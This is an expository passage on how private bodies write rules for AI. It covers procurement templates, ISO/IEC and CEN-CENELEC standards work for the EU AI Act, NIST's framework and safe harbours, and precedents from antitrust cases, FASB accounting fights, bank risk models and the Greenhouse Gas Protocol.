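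Suppose a city employee pays $20 a month for a transcription tool whose terms allow the vendor to train on recordings. The employee records a disciplinary hearing, and a colleague's medical details later appear in the tool's answers to another customer. The city is accountable to that colleague, but the vendor has complied with its terms. Under GSA's wording, training on the recording would itself have breached the contract and given the buyer a claim against the vendor.

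GSA's first draft, from March 2026, shifted even more risk to sellers. Crowell & Moring's *AI for Government* (2026) explains that the draft would have overridden a seller's commercial terms, including terms the government had already accepted. It would also have made contractors responsible for whether the AI companies behind their products complied, so a small software firm could have been answerable for a model it had no way to inspect.

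Buyers can use contracts to make policy that has little to do with protecting themselves. The March draft would have limited contractors to "American AI Systems" and required systems to produce outputs for "all lawful purposes". A revised draft dropped the second requirement. EPIC (2026) and three other groups welcomed that change but still objected to the revised draft's "unbiased AI" principles as ill-defined. An agency could use such a clause to influence what a chatbot may say without a vote in Congress.

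Few buyers have the federal government's bargaining power. Vendors often told cities that the information requested on a FactSheet was their intellectual property. Rebecca, an IT director whose city required an AI review before any purchase, turned down a vendor that called its basic performance data "proprietary". In other cities, reviewers could not reject vendors, and many purchases went ahead anyway. The Open Contracting Partnership's *Contract clauses* warns that demands a vendor cannot meet may delay or prevent a deal. The coalition's response is to have hundreds of agencies ask the same questions, so that a vendor that refuses to answer loses more than one small sale.

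### Employers

There is much less evidence about private employers, who rarely publish their internal policies. They can borrow from the public sector, and IAPP's *EU model contractual clauses for AI procurement* recommends the EU text to companies as a library of useful clauses. They can also download a template from an AI governance company. FairNow's *Download Free AI Procurement Policy Template* recommends vendor assessments, audit rights and data ownership clauses, so it largely favors the buyer. The same page promotes FairNow's guide to certification under an AI management standard. An employer who starts from this template may get a sensible policy that also calls for more outside help than a small company needs.

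### A borrowed policy or none

Without a template, many small bodies would probably accept a vendor's terms and have no policy at all. The coalition's working groups spent hundreds of hours on their templates, which a town with one IT employee could not spare. The Federation of American Scientists argues for standard clauses by citing Michigan, whose contracts for benefit fraud-detection software had no terms on transparency, bias testing or audits. Some government contracts last ten years or more, so a missing clause can do harm long after the people who signed have left.

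A template can also give a cautious employee some authority. A clerk who worries about a new tool can cite a written rule to ask for the FactSheet and hold up the purchase until it arrives, instead of having only a personal opinion to set against a sales demonstration. But someone still has to understand the answers. Jennifer, a privacy specialist in one of the cities, said her department asked vendors for statistical measures of accuracy but didn't know which results were good enough.

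Borrowed policies also become outdated quickly. TeachAI's sample provides for a review at least once a year, but only 47% of the state documents provide for any regular review. Only 22% mention AI companion apps, and most of those documents were published or updated in 2026.

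## Technical standards committees

A company that follows a technical standard sometimes gains legal protection, which a town does not get from adopting a ready-made AI policy. A standard describes an agreed way to make, test or manage something, such as the thread on a pipe or the records an AI developer keeps. Private committees write most standards, and their members are mainly volunteers whose employers pay for their time.

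### From proposal to ballot

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) run a joint committee on AI, known as SC 42. Countries take part through national standards bodies, such as DIN in Germany. A project begins when enough of these bodies vote for a proposal and offer experts to work on it. The experts form a working group, where they speak for themselves rather than for their countries, and an editor turns their contributions into a draft. The national bodies then comment and vote on the draft.

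Working groups decide by consensus, which allows some members to disagree as long as no important group keeps up its opposition on a point of substance. The convenor, who runs the meetings, judges when there is consensus. In ISO's final ballot, a draft passes if at least two-thirds of the participating countries that vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. If 22 countries vote in favour and eight vote against, the draft fails because more than a quarter of the votes are against.

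Two of Europe's standards bodies are CEN and CENELEC, which covers electrical technology. According to their annex to the European Commission's February 2026 reply to an inquiry by the EU's ombudsman, a finished draft goes through a public enquiry, a formal vote by the national bodies and ratification. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) explains that anyone in a member country can comment during the enquiry, even without belonging to the national body. By then the working group has settled the structure and most of the wording, so a newcomer is in much the same position as someone who comments on a proposed federal rule.

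### Staff time, travel and editors

Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, interviewed more than ten people active in European AI standards for its investigation *Bias baked in* (2025). An officer on one national committee estimated that about twenty people follow the work and at most five write the text. Experts usually pay for their own travel and hotels. One person from a nonprofit needed nine months to get access to the documents.

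A large company can join the national body in every country where it has an office. One expert described people from seven countries who raised their hands to make similar points and turned out to have the same line manager. Consultants make such patterns harder to see because they do not have to say who is paying them.

A working group often starts with no draft and a call for contributions. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in standard-setting for years, said that companies offer their internal policies as a starting point because a standard close to those policies is easier for them to meet. Editors also have an advantage, although their wording needs the group's approval. Of seven ISO and IEC standards on the European committee's list that named an editor, six had an editor from a company, including two from Microsoft and one from IBM.

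A company that sends engineers to meetings for three years may also be doing work that nobody else will do. In his slides *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act*, Davenport, the academic who convenes the European working group on data and bias, asks for more contributors. He wrote "help welcomed" next to the planned section on measures of bias.

### How a voluntary standard gains legal force

The most direct way to make a standard binding is to incorporate it by reference into law. The National Fire Protection Association, a private body, publishes the National Electrical Code, which American states and cities have long adopted. Electricians who ignore the code in those places break the law. Since 1996, a federal statute has also required US agencies to use standards from voluntary consensus bodies where practical, instead of writing their own.

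A safe harbour protects companies that follow a standard without requiring them to follow it. Ohio created one for cybersecurity in 2018. A company sued there over a data breach can defend itself by showing that its security programme reasonably conformed to a recognised framework.

Since 1985, many EU product laws have stated only the essential requirements and left the technical details to European standards bodies. The European Commission requests a standard, reviews the result and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows this "harmonised" standard is then presumed to meet the requirements it covers, which is known as the presumption of conformity. A company can use another method, but it must show that the method meets the law's requirements.

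*European AI Standards* (Kilian, Jäck and Ebel, 2025), which draws on interviews with 23 European organisations that develop AI, calls harmonised standards the cornerstone of efficient compliance with the AI Act. A ten-person firm without a lawyer would have little reason to comply any other way, so a voluntary standard can become the default for most of a market.

The EU's Court of Justice treated harmonised standards as part of EU law in *James Elliott Construction* (2016). In a 2024 case brought by the American nonprofit Public.Resource.Org, it ruled that the public interest required the Commission to disclose them. The Commission argues that this duty does not extend to drafts or minutes, because a standard has no legal effect until it is cited in the Official Journal. The public may therefore never learn who argued for which sentence of a standard, even after it applies to them and they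 can read it.

### NIST's framework and the state safe harbours

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US federal agency, published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023 after Congress asked for one. Companies, universities and civil society groups commented on the drafts, but NIST was responsible for the text. The framework groups its advice under four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. An organisation using it decides who is responsible for AI risks, works out where a system could do harm, tests for those harms and then chooses how to respond.

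The framework is voluntary and lets each organisation decide how much risk to tolerate. That is sensible in a guide for everyone from hospitals to banks, but it causes problems when a state uses it as a safe harbour. A company could carry out every step, accept a risk that most outsiders would reject, and still argue that it had followed the framework.

A Texas AI law that took effect on 1 January 2026 includes a safe harbour. A company has a defence if it discovered a violation through an internal review and substantially complied with NIST's companion profile for generative AI or another recognised framework. This is a smaller concession than it may seem, because the law mostly forbids intentional misuse and only the attorney general can enforce it. The defence should still be in force, since the Texas legislature has no regular session between June 2025 and January 2027.

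Colorado's 2024 law offered a defence to companies that found and corrected a violation, and it named both NIST's framework and the international standard ISO/IEC 42001. Legislators postponed the law until the end of June 2026 and continued to debate replacing it, so the 2024 text is a poor guide to what a company can rely on now.

Because the Texas law refers to the most recent version of NIST's profile, NIST can change the terms of the defence without a vote in Texas. In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the main framework. If NIST made similar cuts to the profile, a Texas company could stop checking for problems in those areas and perhaps keep the defence.

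### ISO/IEC 42001

ISO and IEC published the standard ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. It sets out how an organisation should manage its work on AI, for instance by adopting a policy, assigning responsibilities, assessing risks and auditing itself. Outside auditors can certify that an organisation meets the standard. The certificate covers how the organisation manages AI, so it does not guarantee that any particular product is accurate or fair.

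According to Corporate Europe Observatory, a Microsoft employee edited the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 and also became the European editor for the same subject. An expert who sat on both the international and European committees said that large American technology companies pushed hard for Europe to use the standard for the AI Act's rules on quality management.

The ISO standard fitted the AI Act badly. Sebastian Hallensleben, who chaired the European committee, pointed out that the standard deals with organisations and their processes, while the Act deals with products. Risk also has a different meaning in each text. In the standard, it means risk to the organisation, so an insurer could treat a possible lawsuit over its pricing software as a risk and higher profits as an opportunity, and weigh one against the other. Under the Act, the relevant risk is harm to the customer's health,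 safety and fundamental rights.

The European Commission ruled that ISO/IEC 42001 was unsuitable for meeting this part of the Act. The European committee went through the standard line by line, keeping what fitted and writing new text for the rest. The dispute delayed the start of that work by more than a year. But the case shows that a public authority can reject an industry-edited text if the law sets a requirement to compare the text with and the authority has staff who understand both.

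### JTC 21 and the EU's AI Act

CEN and CENELEC created Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21) in June 2021. In May 2023 the Commission asked them for standards on ten aspects of AI, including risk management, human oversight and cybersecurity. These standards are for systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as some used in education and at work.

Earlier harmonised standards mostly dealt with physical safety, such as how easily a toy catches fire. The researchers Mélanie Gornet and Winston Maxwell observed that the AI Act is the first EU law to use such standards to show compliance with fundamental rights. Hallensleben told Corporate Europe Observatory that standards bodies tend to focus more on processes than on outcomes, which can make outcomes harder to enforce.

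In the case of the retailer whose hiring software favoured younger applicants, a process standard might only require the software company to measure the gap between age groups, record it and describe its response. The company might meet that standard even if the retailer interviewed no additional older applicants. An outcome standard could set the largest gap allowed.

#### Who sits on the committee

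CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of JTC 21's members. Under their code of conduct, participants are not to reveal one another's identity or affiliation without consent. Corporate Europe Observatory therefore searched LinkedIn for people described, by themselves or others, as involved in the committee. It found 143 people, including a few from conference pages and similar sources.

| Group | People found | Share |
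|---|---:|---:|
| Corporations | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |

Corporations and consultancies together made up 55%. More than half of the corporate representatives came from European companies, though most of those companies had only one person on the list. Microsoft and IBM each had four current employees.

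The list was incomplete, since the Commission put the number of experts at more than 200, and the investigators could not confirm everyone on it. They saw no reason to think the self-reporting was biased, but consultants who sell advice on AI rules have a stronger reason than civil servants to advertise their committee work on LinkedIn.

In January 2025 the Commission accepted that industry made up the majority of JTC 21's experts and called this a functional feature of technical standards. In a February 2026 reply, however, it cited a questionnaire showing that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. JTC 21's own task group on inclusiveness had launched the questionnaire in March 2025, and the results are on a platform that requires a login.

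The two counts may differ mainly in how they treat consultants. If the questionnaire classed consultants as independents, the companies' share of Corporate Europe Observatory's own list would be 38%. Neither count measures who wrote the text. Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three national delegations. These delegations have votes, but their heads must present the position that the national committee agreed. The four organisations that represent small businesses, consumers, workers and environmental groups under EU law have no vote.

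These groups have some influence. An organisation for small businesses convenes the working group writing the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. EU grants average €1.37 million a year for the consumer organisation and €366,000 for the trade unions, but that money has to cover standards on every subject, not just AI.

Corporate Europe Observatory took its complaint about secrecy to the ombudsman, who opened an inquiry in September 2025. The organisation wanted the Commission to apply the disclosure and conflict-of-interest rules that govern the Commission's own expert groups. The Commission replied that the conflict rules would exclude every company that provides AI systems. That is a good reason not to copy the rules in full, but a weaker one for hiding who employs each expert. The Commission defended that secrecy mainly by citing the standards bodies'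 private status and business model.

In a letter of 30 April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the European Ombudsman noted that the Court had not decided whether the public interest also requires access to minutes and lists of participants. The inquiry ended on 25 November without a finding of maladministration, according to the case record published with the European Commission's reply. Two days later, in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), the Ombudsman still announced a request for more openness.

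#### Delays

The Commission originally wanted the standards in 2025. The argument over ISO/IEC 42001 used up part of that time. Some people told Corporate Europe Observatory that large companies might be delaying on purpose because they preferred to work at ISO. The newsletter adamleonsmith attributes the delay to a tight timetable, limited resources, an unusually large and diverse committee, and legal requirements that no existing standard covered.

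In February 2025, a Commission review of all the drafts found problems with their level of detail, their scope and how they fitted together. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) says a small group of already active experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts. A small group can write faster, but the most active experts are often those whose employers can give them time for the work.

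Meanwhile, the EU postponed the duties for high-risk systems, such as hiring software, by 16 months to 2 December 2027 (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*). The Commission proposed the delay partly because the standards were missing. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, argues that the EU only bought itself time. The postponement leaves job applicants without the Act's protection for 16 more months, whether or not any company wanted that result.

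In February 2026 the Commission had not yet cited any harmonised standard for the Act. Drafts finished at the end of the year would not have legal force immediately, because the Commission must first review each one. The Commission can also write its own rules, called common specifications. In the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn*, the legal scholars Karen Yeung and Shaw recommend this for politically contested digital products. The Commission said it had no plans to write common specifications, though it might reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate.

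### The Frontier Model Forum

JTC 21's standards do not cover the general-purpose models behind chatbots, for which the EU has a separate code of practice. Developers of the most advanced models have written technical guidance through the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024, and only companies that develop such models can be members. The forum's technical reports cover risk thresholds, safeguards, tests for dangerous abilities and the use of outside assessors.

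The forum published several of these reports within a few months in 2025, while JTC 21 was falling behind schedule. The forum's members know from experience which tests work, and they can share information about biological or cyber risks that would be unsafe to discuss in an open committee. The reports are free, whereas ISO charges for most of its standards. But national bodies do not vote on the reports, and consumer groups and unions are not represented. US federal policy on voluntary consensus standards calls for openness, a balance of interests and a right of appeal, which the forum is not set up to provide.

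The reports have no legal force, but California's SB 53 could give them some weight. It requires large developers to describe how they incorporate national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices" into their safety frameworks. It doesn't specify whose consensus counts, so a developer could cite a forum report that its own staff helped write.

### Steel conduit and boiler parts

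Two cases that reached the US Supreme Court show how companies have abused standards committees. In 1980, the National Fire Protection Association was about to vote on whether its electrical code should allow plastic conduit, the piping that protects electrical wires. Indian Head, a plastic conduit maker, had proposed the change and an expert panel had approved it, but it still needed a majority at the association's annual meeting.

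Allied Tube, the country's largest maker of steel conduit, and other steel companies recruited 230 people, including a sales director's wife, to join the association and vote against the proposal. The companies spent more than $100,000 on memberships and expenses, and their organisers directed the voters with walkie-talkies and hand signals. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390 and would have passed without the recruits' votes.

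Allied had not broken any of the association's rules. When Indian Head sued, Allied argued that its campaign counted as lobbying because so many states turned the code into law. American antitrust law generally protects lobbying, even by companies that want to hurt a competitor. In *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court rejected this argument by seven votes to two. It reasoned that a private association is not a legislature, and that companies with money at stake had made the decision. Companies could still present evidence to the association and lobby lawmakers directly. Indian Head kept its award of $3.8 million, which the law tripled.

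The other case involved a single letter. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) publishes a boiler code that most states had adopted. McDonnell & Miller was the leading maker of devices that cut off a boiler's fuel when its water runs low, and a smaller company, Hydrolevel, had begun to win customers with a device that included a time delay. A McDonnell & Miller vice-president was also vice-chair of the ASME subcommittee responsible for the part of the code that covered these cutoffs.

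In 1971 a vice president of McDonnell & Miller, which made fuel cutoffs for boilers, sat on a subcommittee of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME). He and the subcommittee's chair helped to draft a question to ASME about cutoffs with a time delay, a feature of the device sold by a competitor, Hydrolevel. ASME's staff passed the question to the chair, who wrote the reply. It went out on ASME's letterhead and implied that a device like Hydrolevel's was unsafe, and McDonnell & Miller's salespeople used it to discourage customers from buying Hydrolevel's product. In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that ASME was liable because the volunteers had appeared to act with its authority, even though ASME had neither approved the scheme nor gained from it. The Court expected the threat of damages to make standards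 bodies supervise their volunteers.

ASME afterwards tightened its conflict-of-interest rules and had more people review its answers to questions about the code. The fire association now requires 180 days of membership before people can vote at its technical meeting. The American National Standards Institute, which accredits standards developers, aims to prevent any single interest from making up a majority of a committee, or more than a third for safety standards. Companies that sell AI and companies that only use it would probably count as separate interests, so Corporate Europe Observatory's figures don't show whether JTC 21 would pass that test.

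The seven colleagues with one line manager are a milder version of Allied's 230 recruits. Antitrust law would be little help against them if they produced a weak standard for the whole industry. Indian Head and Hydrolevel were competitors that could point to lost sales, but a job applicant rejected by biased software doesn't compete with anyone on the committee and would need a different legal claim.

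### Where standards have worked

ASME's boiler code also shows why governments rely on such committees. In 1905, a boiler explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people. ASME issued its first boiler code about ten years later, states adopted it, and explosions became much rarer even though boilers ran at higher pressures. Better steel and regular inspections also contributed to the decline.

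Standards also let products work together. When much of central Baltimore burned in 1904, fire crews came from other cities, but many of their hoses did not fit Baltimore's hydrants. A common coupling size solves that problem wherever cities adopt it. The historians Yates and Murphy, whom Corporate Europe Observatory cites, argue that engineers' committees produced useful standards much sooner than the market would have, and that governments were rarely willing to set them.

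Manufacturers and the public mostly want the same thing from standards for boilers and hoses, and failures are hard to hide. Some standards work on AI is similar, such as agreeing on terms or on what a system's logs should record. Interests diverge more when a committee decides how much bias or risk is acceptable. In *For a standardisation governance act* (2024), the consumer organisation BEUC proposes that EU law forbid the use of standards to define ethical values or fundamental rights.

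That boundary would be hard to draw. A committee could measure bias in the retailer's software by comparing how many older and younger applicants reach the recruiter, or how often the software ranks qualified applicants in each age group too low. Both measures are technical, but the same software could pass one and fail the other.

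## Accounting standards and bank risk models as precedents

The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), a private organisation, writes the rules that American companies must follow when they report their profits. Congress gave the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) power over these rules in 1934, and the SEC has relied on FASB to write them since 1973. The people who best understand a proposed rule often work for the companies it will bind, a problem that FASB has dealt with for half a century and that AI regulators now face.

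### A private board under a public regulator

The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB) replaced a board of 20 part-time members who kept their jobs in accounting firms and industry, much as the experts on AI standards committees do now. The SEC Historical Society's *Richard C. Adkerson Gallery on the SEC Role in Accounting Standards Setting* explains that the reformers doubted the old board's independence. They gave FASB seven full-time members, chosen by a separate foundation.

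The foundation has changed the voting rules several times, according to the SEC Historical Society. At first, five of the seven members had to support a new standard. The foundation lowered this to four in 1977, raised it back to five in 1991 to slow controversial standards, and returned to four in 2002. It also cut the board to five members in 2008 and restored it to seven in 2010. Hillary Salo will become the next chair in July 2027, according to Cohn (2026), in *Hillary Salo named next FASB chair*.

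FASB's funding changed after accounting scandals at the energy company Enron and the telecoms company WorldCom. In 2002, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which makes public companies pay an annual fee towards the cost of setting accounting standards. The SEC (2003) then confirmed that it recognised FASB's standards as "generally accepted" under securities law. FASB's parent foundation told the SEC that, by 2005, neither it nor FASB took contributions from the accounting profession. CFO Dive (2026) reports that the fee fell by 11% in 2026, from $32.8 million the year before, and covers only part of FASB's $55.3 million budget.

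The new arrangement gave the SEC more influence by requiring it to review the fee every year. *The Social Value of FASB* (Waymire and Basu, 2022) describes how the SEC refused to approve FASB's budget in December 2006 and, by early 2007, had gained a role in nominating and interviewing candidates for the board. The paper cites research concluding that SEC pressure sometimes entirely explains FASB's positions. Dennis Beresford, a former FASB chair, thought the board had still kept a reasonable degree of independence from the SEC, business and accountants.

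Nobody has clearly shown that investors gained from FASB's work. The best evidence Waymire and Basu could find was a study of share prices around the adoption of 138 standards between 1973 and 2009. For 104 of them, prices did not react significantly, and the combined effect was a statistically insignificant fall of 0.07%. Prices may already have reflected many of the standards because investors anticipated them. The study also found signs that the standards made companies easier to value.

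### The fight over stock options

A stock option gives an employee the right to buy shares later at a fixed price. Suppose a company's shares traded at $50, and it gave an engineer an option to buy 1,000 of them at $50. Under the rules of the early 1990s, the company would usually have recorded no expense, because an employee who used the option immediately would gain nothing. But the option was valuable, since the share price might rise. If an investor would have paid $15 per share for the same right, the company had paid the engineer $15,000 without reducing its reported profit.

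FASB proposed in June 1993 that companies record this expense. The Congressional Record's *Financial Accounting Standards Board* index lists letters on the proposal from associations of electronics companies, biotechnology companies and venture capital investors. Opponents argued that nobody could value the options reliably. They also argued that start-ups, which often pay staff in options because they lack cash, would look less profitable and struggle to raise money. In November, Senator Joe Lieberman asked the SEC to stop the project and called FASB's process a sham (Office of Senator Joe Lieberman's *Senator Lieberman Calls For SEC Action On Stock Options* (1993)).

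The six largest accounting firms also objected, and the Senate voted almost unanimously to urge FASB not to proceed. The SEC's chairman, Arthur Levitt, had supported the proposal but advised FASB not to put its own future at risk. According to the SEC Historical Society, FASB backed down and required companies only to disclose the cost. Nearly all of them chose to report it in a footnote, which left their profits unchanged.

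Enron and WorldCom changed the debate over expensing stock options. PLANSPONSOR's *Congress Weighs in on Both Sides of Options Expensing* reports that about 130 companies had recently chosen to record the expense. FASB tried again to require it, and in July 2004 the House of Representatives passed a bill to stall that effort. Two Republican and two Democratic senators responded with a resolution supporting the board (Accounting Today's *Accounting Rulemakers Get Support from Senate* (2004)). This time FASB prevailed, and companies began to apply the new standard in 2005.

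In this case, FASB wrote the draft, and the companies gained an extra decade of higher reported profits by defending the existing rule. The Cato Institute defends private standard-setting, arguing that political interference would damage the integrity of financial statements. The fight over options partly supports that view, because Congress took the companies' side against the board in 1994. But FASB also needed allies in the Senate to hold out ten years later.

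### Goodwill and the rules few people understand

When one company buys another, it usually pays more than the value of the other company's assets minus its debts. Accountants call the difference goodwill. A buyer that pays $100 million for a business with net assets of $60 million acquires $40 million of goodwill. Before 2001, the buyer had to write this off in instalments, for example $4 million a year for ten years, and each instalment reduced its profit. Some mergers qualified for a method called pooling, under which the buyer recorded no goodwill. SEC officials complained that companies were abusing pooling.

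*The Implications of Unverifiable Fair-Value Accounting* (Ramanna, 2007) describes the response to FASB's 1999 proposal to abolish pooling and cut the longest write-off period from 40 years to 20. About 60% of the companies that commented opposed abolishing pooling. Both houses of Congress held hearings, and 13 senators asked the board to wait.

In May 2000, representatives of Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley, three large accounting firms and Columbia Business School met with FASB. A group that included Cisco, Merrill Lynch and the delivery company UPS followed in September. Both groups discussed a different approach, in which the buyer would keep goodwill at its original value and reduce it only after finding that it was worth less. FASB adopted this approach in 2001 but also abolished pooling, as planned.

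In the example, the yearly $4 million expense disappears. The buyer records a loss only if its managers estimate that the goodwill is now worth less than $40 million. Since the estimate depends on the managers' profit forecasts, an outsider can rarely prove it wrong.

Ramanna (2015), in *Thin Political Markets*, uses this case to explain how companies can shape rules with little resistance. He calls a rulemaking process a thin political market if the people with the relevant expertise also have a strong financial interest in the result, and the public pays little attention. He thinks a typical accounting question has between five and 50 real experts worldwide. A government can often counter an industry's influence by hiring independent experts, but this is much harder in accounting because the expertise comes from practical experience that a professor who has never audited a large company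 lacks.

#### The evidence and the objections

Ramanna identified 43 members of Congress who had pressed FASB to keep pooling. On average, companies and associations that favoured pooling had supplied 13.4% of the money these members received from political action committees, compared with 8.9% for other members. He does not conclude that the money bought their positions, since donors usually give to politicians who already agree with them.

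He also found that support for the new goodwill rule was higher among companies that would have more room for judgement under it, such as those with many large divisions or with assets that have no market price. Of 31 companies that had defended pooling and then commented on FASB's revised draft, 18 wanted a version close to the final standard, and five preferred write-offs in instalments.

Ramanna and Watts, in *Evidence on the use of unverifiable estimates in required goodwill impairment*, examined what companies did with this freedom. They selected companies whose shares were worth less in total than the net assets on their books, which suggested that the goodwill had lost value. They found that only 31% recorded a loss, and that companies were less likely to record one if it might affect the chief executive's bonus. But a low share price may also mean that a company's factories or patents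 are worth less than its accounts show, and the rules for writing those down are different. Some of the other 69% may therefore have followed the goodwill rule correctly.

Skinner (2008), in *Discussion of "The implications of unverifiable fair-value accounting"*, doubted that the companies had lobbied for a rule they could manipulate and offered "a more benign explanation". Ramanna accepts that some may just have disliked writing off goodwill in instalments, which was also arbitrary, since nobody knows whether goodwill lasts ten years or 40. He also accepts that FASB may have offered the new rule as a concession so that it could abolish pooling. The companies did not win completely, because they lost pooling, the method they had first tried to keep.

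The market was not entirely thin, either, since FASB received more than 200 letters on its first proposal and two congressional committees discussed it in public. But only FASB supported the proposal at the Senate hearing, and the public process did not help much because almost everyone who came was on the same side.

#### What auditors and courts add

Auditors must check a company's goodwill estimates, but they have limited their own responsibility for them. The auditor Ernst & Young did not resist these estimates when FASB was considering them. Ramanna reports that when shareholders later sued the firm over a client's goodwill, its lawyers called such estimates "inherently judgmental and predictive", and the firm won.

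The SEC has had more success against a company. In 2024 it penalised UPS for keeping too much goodwill on its books for its freight business. UPS had lobbied for the new approach in 2000. An SEC official quoted by Columbia Business School said UPS had repeatedly ignored its own well-founded estimates of what the business would sell for. The SEC could compare those estimates with the published figure.

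Ramanna proposes that lobbyists who meet FASB declare, under penalty of liability, that their position serves the public interest. He also wants outside experts to review the board's work every ten years and business schools to honour executives who act responsibly. The review seems the most useful, although he admits the reviewers would know less than the insiders. The declaration would be hard to enforce, because a banker can sincerely believe a rule is good for both banks and the public.

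### When banks measure their own risk

Bank risk models are the closest parallel to company safety frameworks, because banks measure their own risks and regulators rely on the results. Regulators from the main financial centres agree on common rules through the Basel Committee, including how much capital (shareholders' money that can absorb losses) a bank needs for its trading. Since the late 1990s, banks have been able to calculate this amount with their own models.

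The models estimate value-at-risk, the loss that a bank expects to exceed only rarely. Suppose a bank looks back over 1,000 trading days and finds that it lost more than $9.5 million on ten of them. Its one-day value-at-risk at the 99% level is $9.5 million. A common method multiplies this by the square root of ten to get a figure for ten days, which is about $30 million. The capital requirement in the basic version of the rule is

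capital = k × ten-day value-at-risk,

where *k* is normally 3. The bank therefore needs $90 million.

Value-at-risk does not measure how large the worst losses are. If ten daily losses exceed a value-at-risk of $10 million, all ten could be close to $10 million, or one could be $500 million. Later Basel rules use the average of the worst losses instead.

#### Why a bank might report too little

If a bank reports $24 million instead of $30 million, its required capital falls from $90 million to $72 million. Supervisors check for underreporting by counting exceptions, the days on which a bank loses more than its one-day figure. An accurate model should produce two or three exceptions a year. The multiplier *k* stays at 3 if there are four or fewer, rises to between 3 and 4 if there are five to nine, and rises to 4 if there are ten or more.

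If the bank's daily results follow a bell curve, understating its risk by a fifth will produce about eight exceptions a year. The Basel scale then sets *k* at 3.75, so the bank's required capital is $90 million (3.75 × $24 million). This penalty restores the capital the bank should have had from the start, but for up to a year it has operated with less. The bank may also be lucky and have few exceptions, and a bank short of capital has good reason to take that chance.

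Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, tested whether banks understate their risk, using 497 quarterly reports from large American, Canadian and European institutions between 2002 and 2013. An accurate model should produce 0.63 exceptions a quarter. The banks averaged 0.54, so they did not understate their risk over the whole period. They averaged only 0.09 from 2002 to 2006, which suggests they were overcautious, but 1.52 from 2007 to 2009, during the financial crisis.

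When a bank's capital fell by one standard deviation, a typical amount of variation in the sample, it had 1.17 more exceptions in the next quarter. This estimate controls for lasting differences between banks and for conditions that affected all of them in the same quarter. The link was stronger at banks with large trading operations and when the whole financial system was under stress.

Begley and colleagues tested whether weak banks had worse models, especially during the crisis, by comparing banks on either side of the line between four and five exceptions. Banks just above the line had already drawn extra scrutiny, so they had less to lose from another exception. They had almost five times as many exceptions in the following quarter as banks just below it. A bank's model probably does not get much worse at exactly that point, so the result supports the view that some banks deliberately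 understated their risk. Bad markets could still have caused exceptions in both quarters, although the main result held when the researchers took earlier exceptions into account.

Banks can also make the check itself easier to pass. Frésard and Pérignon (2010) found that most banks tested their models against results that included fees, commissions and profits from trading within the day. A bank that loses $11 million on its investments but earns $2 million in fees records a loss of only $9 million, which can avoid an exception. They estimated that this could significantly reduce the capital a bank needs.

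#### Floors under the models

In 2017, the Basel Committee agreed to limit how much banks can lower their capital requirements by using their own risk models. Regulators also have a standard formula, which weights a bank's assets by their risk. The risk-weighted total a bank uses must be at least 72.5% of the formula's total. If the formula gives $100 billion and the bank's models give $60 billion, the bank must use $72.5 billion.

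A capital floor works even when supervisors can't tell what is wrong with a bank's model. But it can make a careful bank hold too much capital if its assets are safer than the formula assumes, and it gives banks something new to lobby over. Governments also decide for themselves how to apply the Basel rules. American agencies proposed new capital requirements for banks of all sizes on 19 March 2026, according to a law firm's summary published by Columbia Law School.

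### The Greenhouse Gas Protocol

Many companies calculate their greenhouse gas emissions with the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, a template that the World Resources Institute, an environmental institute, wrote with the World Business Council for Sustainable Development, a business group. Its first corporate standard, published in 2001, divides emissions into three scopes. Scope 1 covers what a company emits itself, scope 2 covers emissions from the electricity and other energy it buys, and scope 3 covers all other emissions connected with its business, such as those of its suppliers.

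The protocol was voluntary, but it was already the usual method for reporting emissions when California enacted SB 253 in 2023. The law requires companies that do business in the state and have annual revenue above $1 billion to report their emissions in line with the protocol, and it names both the protocol and the two organizations that wrote it. From 2033, the state's air regulator may adopt a different standard if it finds one that serves the law's aims better.

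Technology companies disagree about how the protocol should count electricity, a question that matters more as they build data centres for AI. Suppose a data centre uses 50 megawatt-hours by day and 50 by night, on a grid that emits 0.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour. Its owner buys certificates for 100 megawatt-hours of daytime solar power.

| Method | Reported emissions |
|---|---:|
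| Average emissions of the local grid | 40 tonnes |
| Certificates matched to use over a whole year | 0 tonnes |
| Certificates matched hour by hour | 20 tonnes |

Since 2015, the protocol has asked companies to report both of the first two figures, but they can advertise the lower one. In October 2025, the protocol proposed replacing yearly matching with hourly matching and requiring clean power to come from a region that could plausibly supply the buyer. Google, which wants to run on clean power at every hour of the day by 2030, supports hourly matching.

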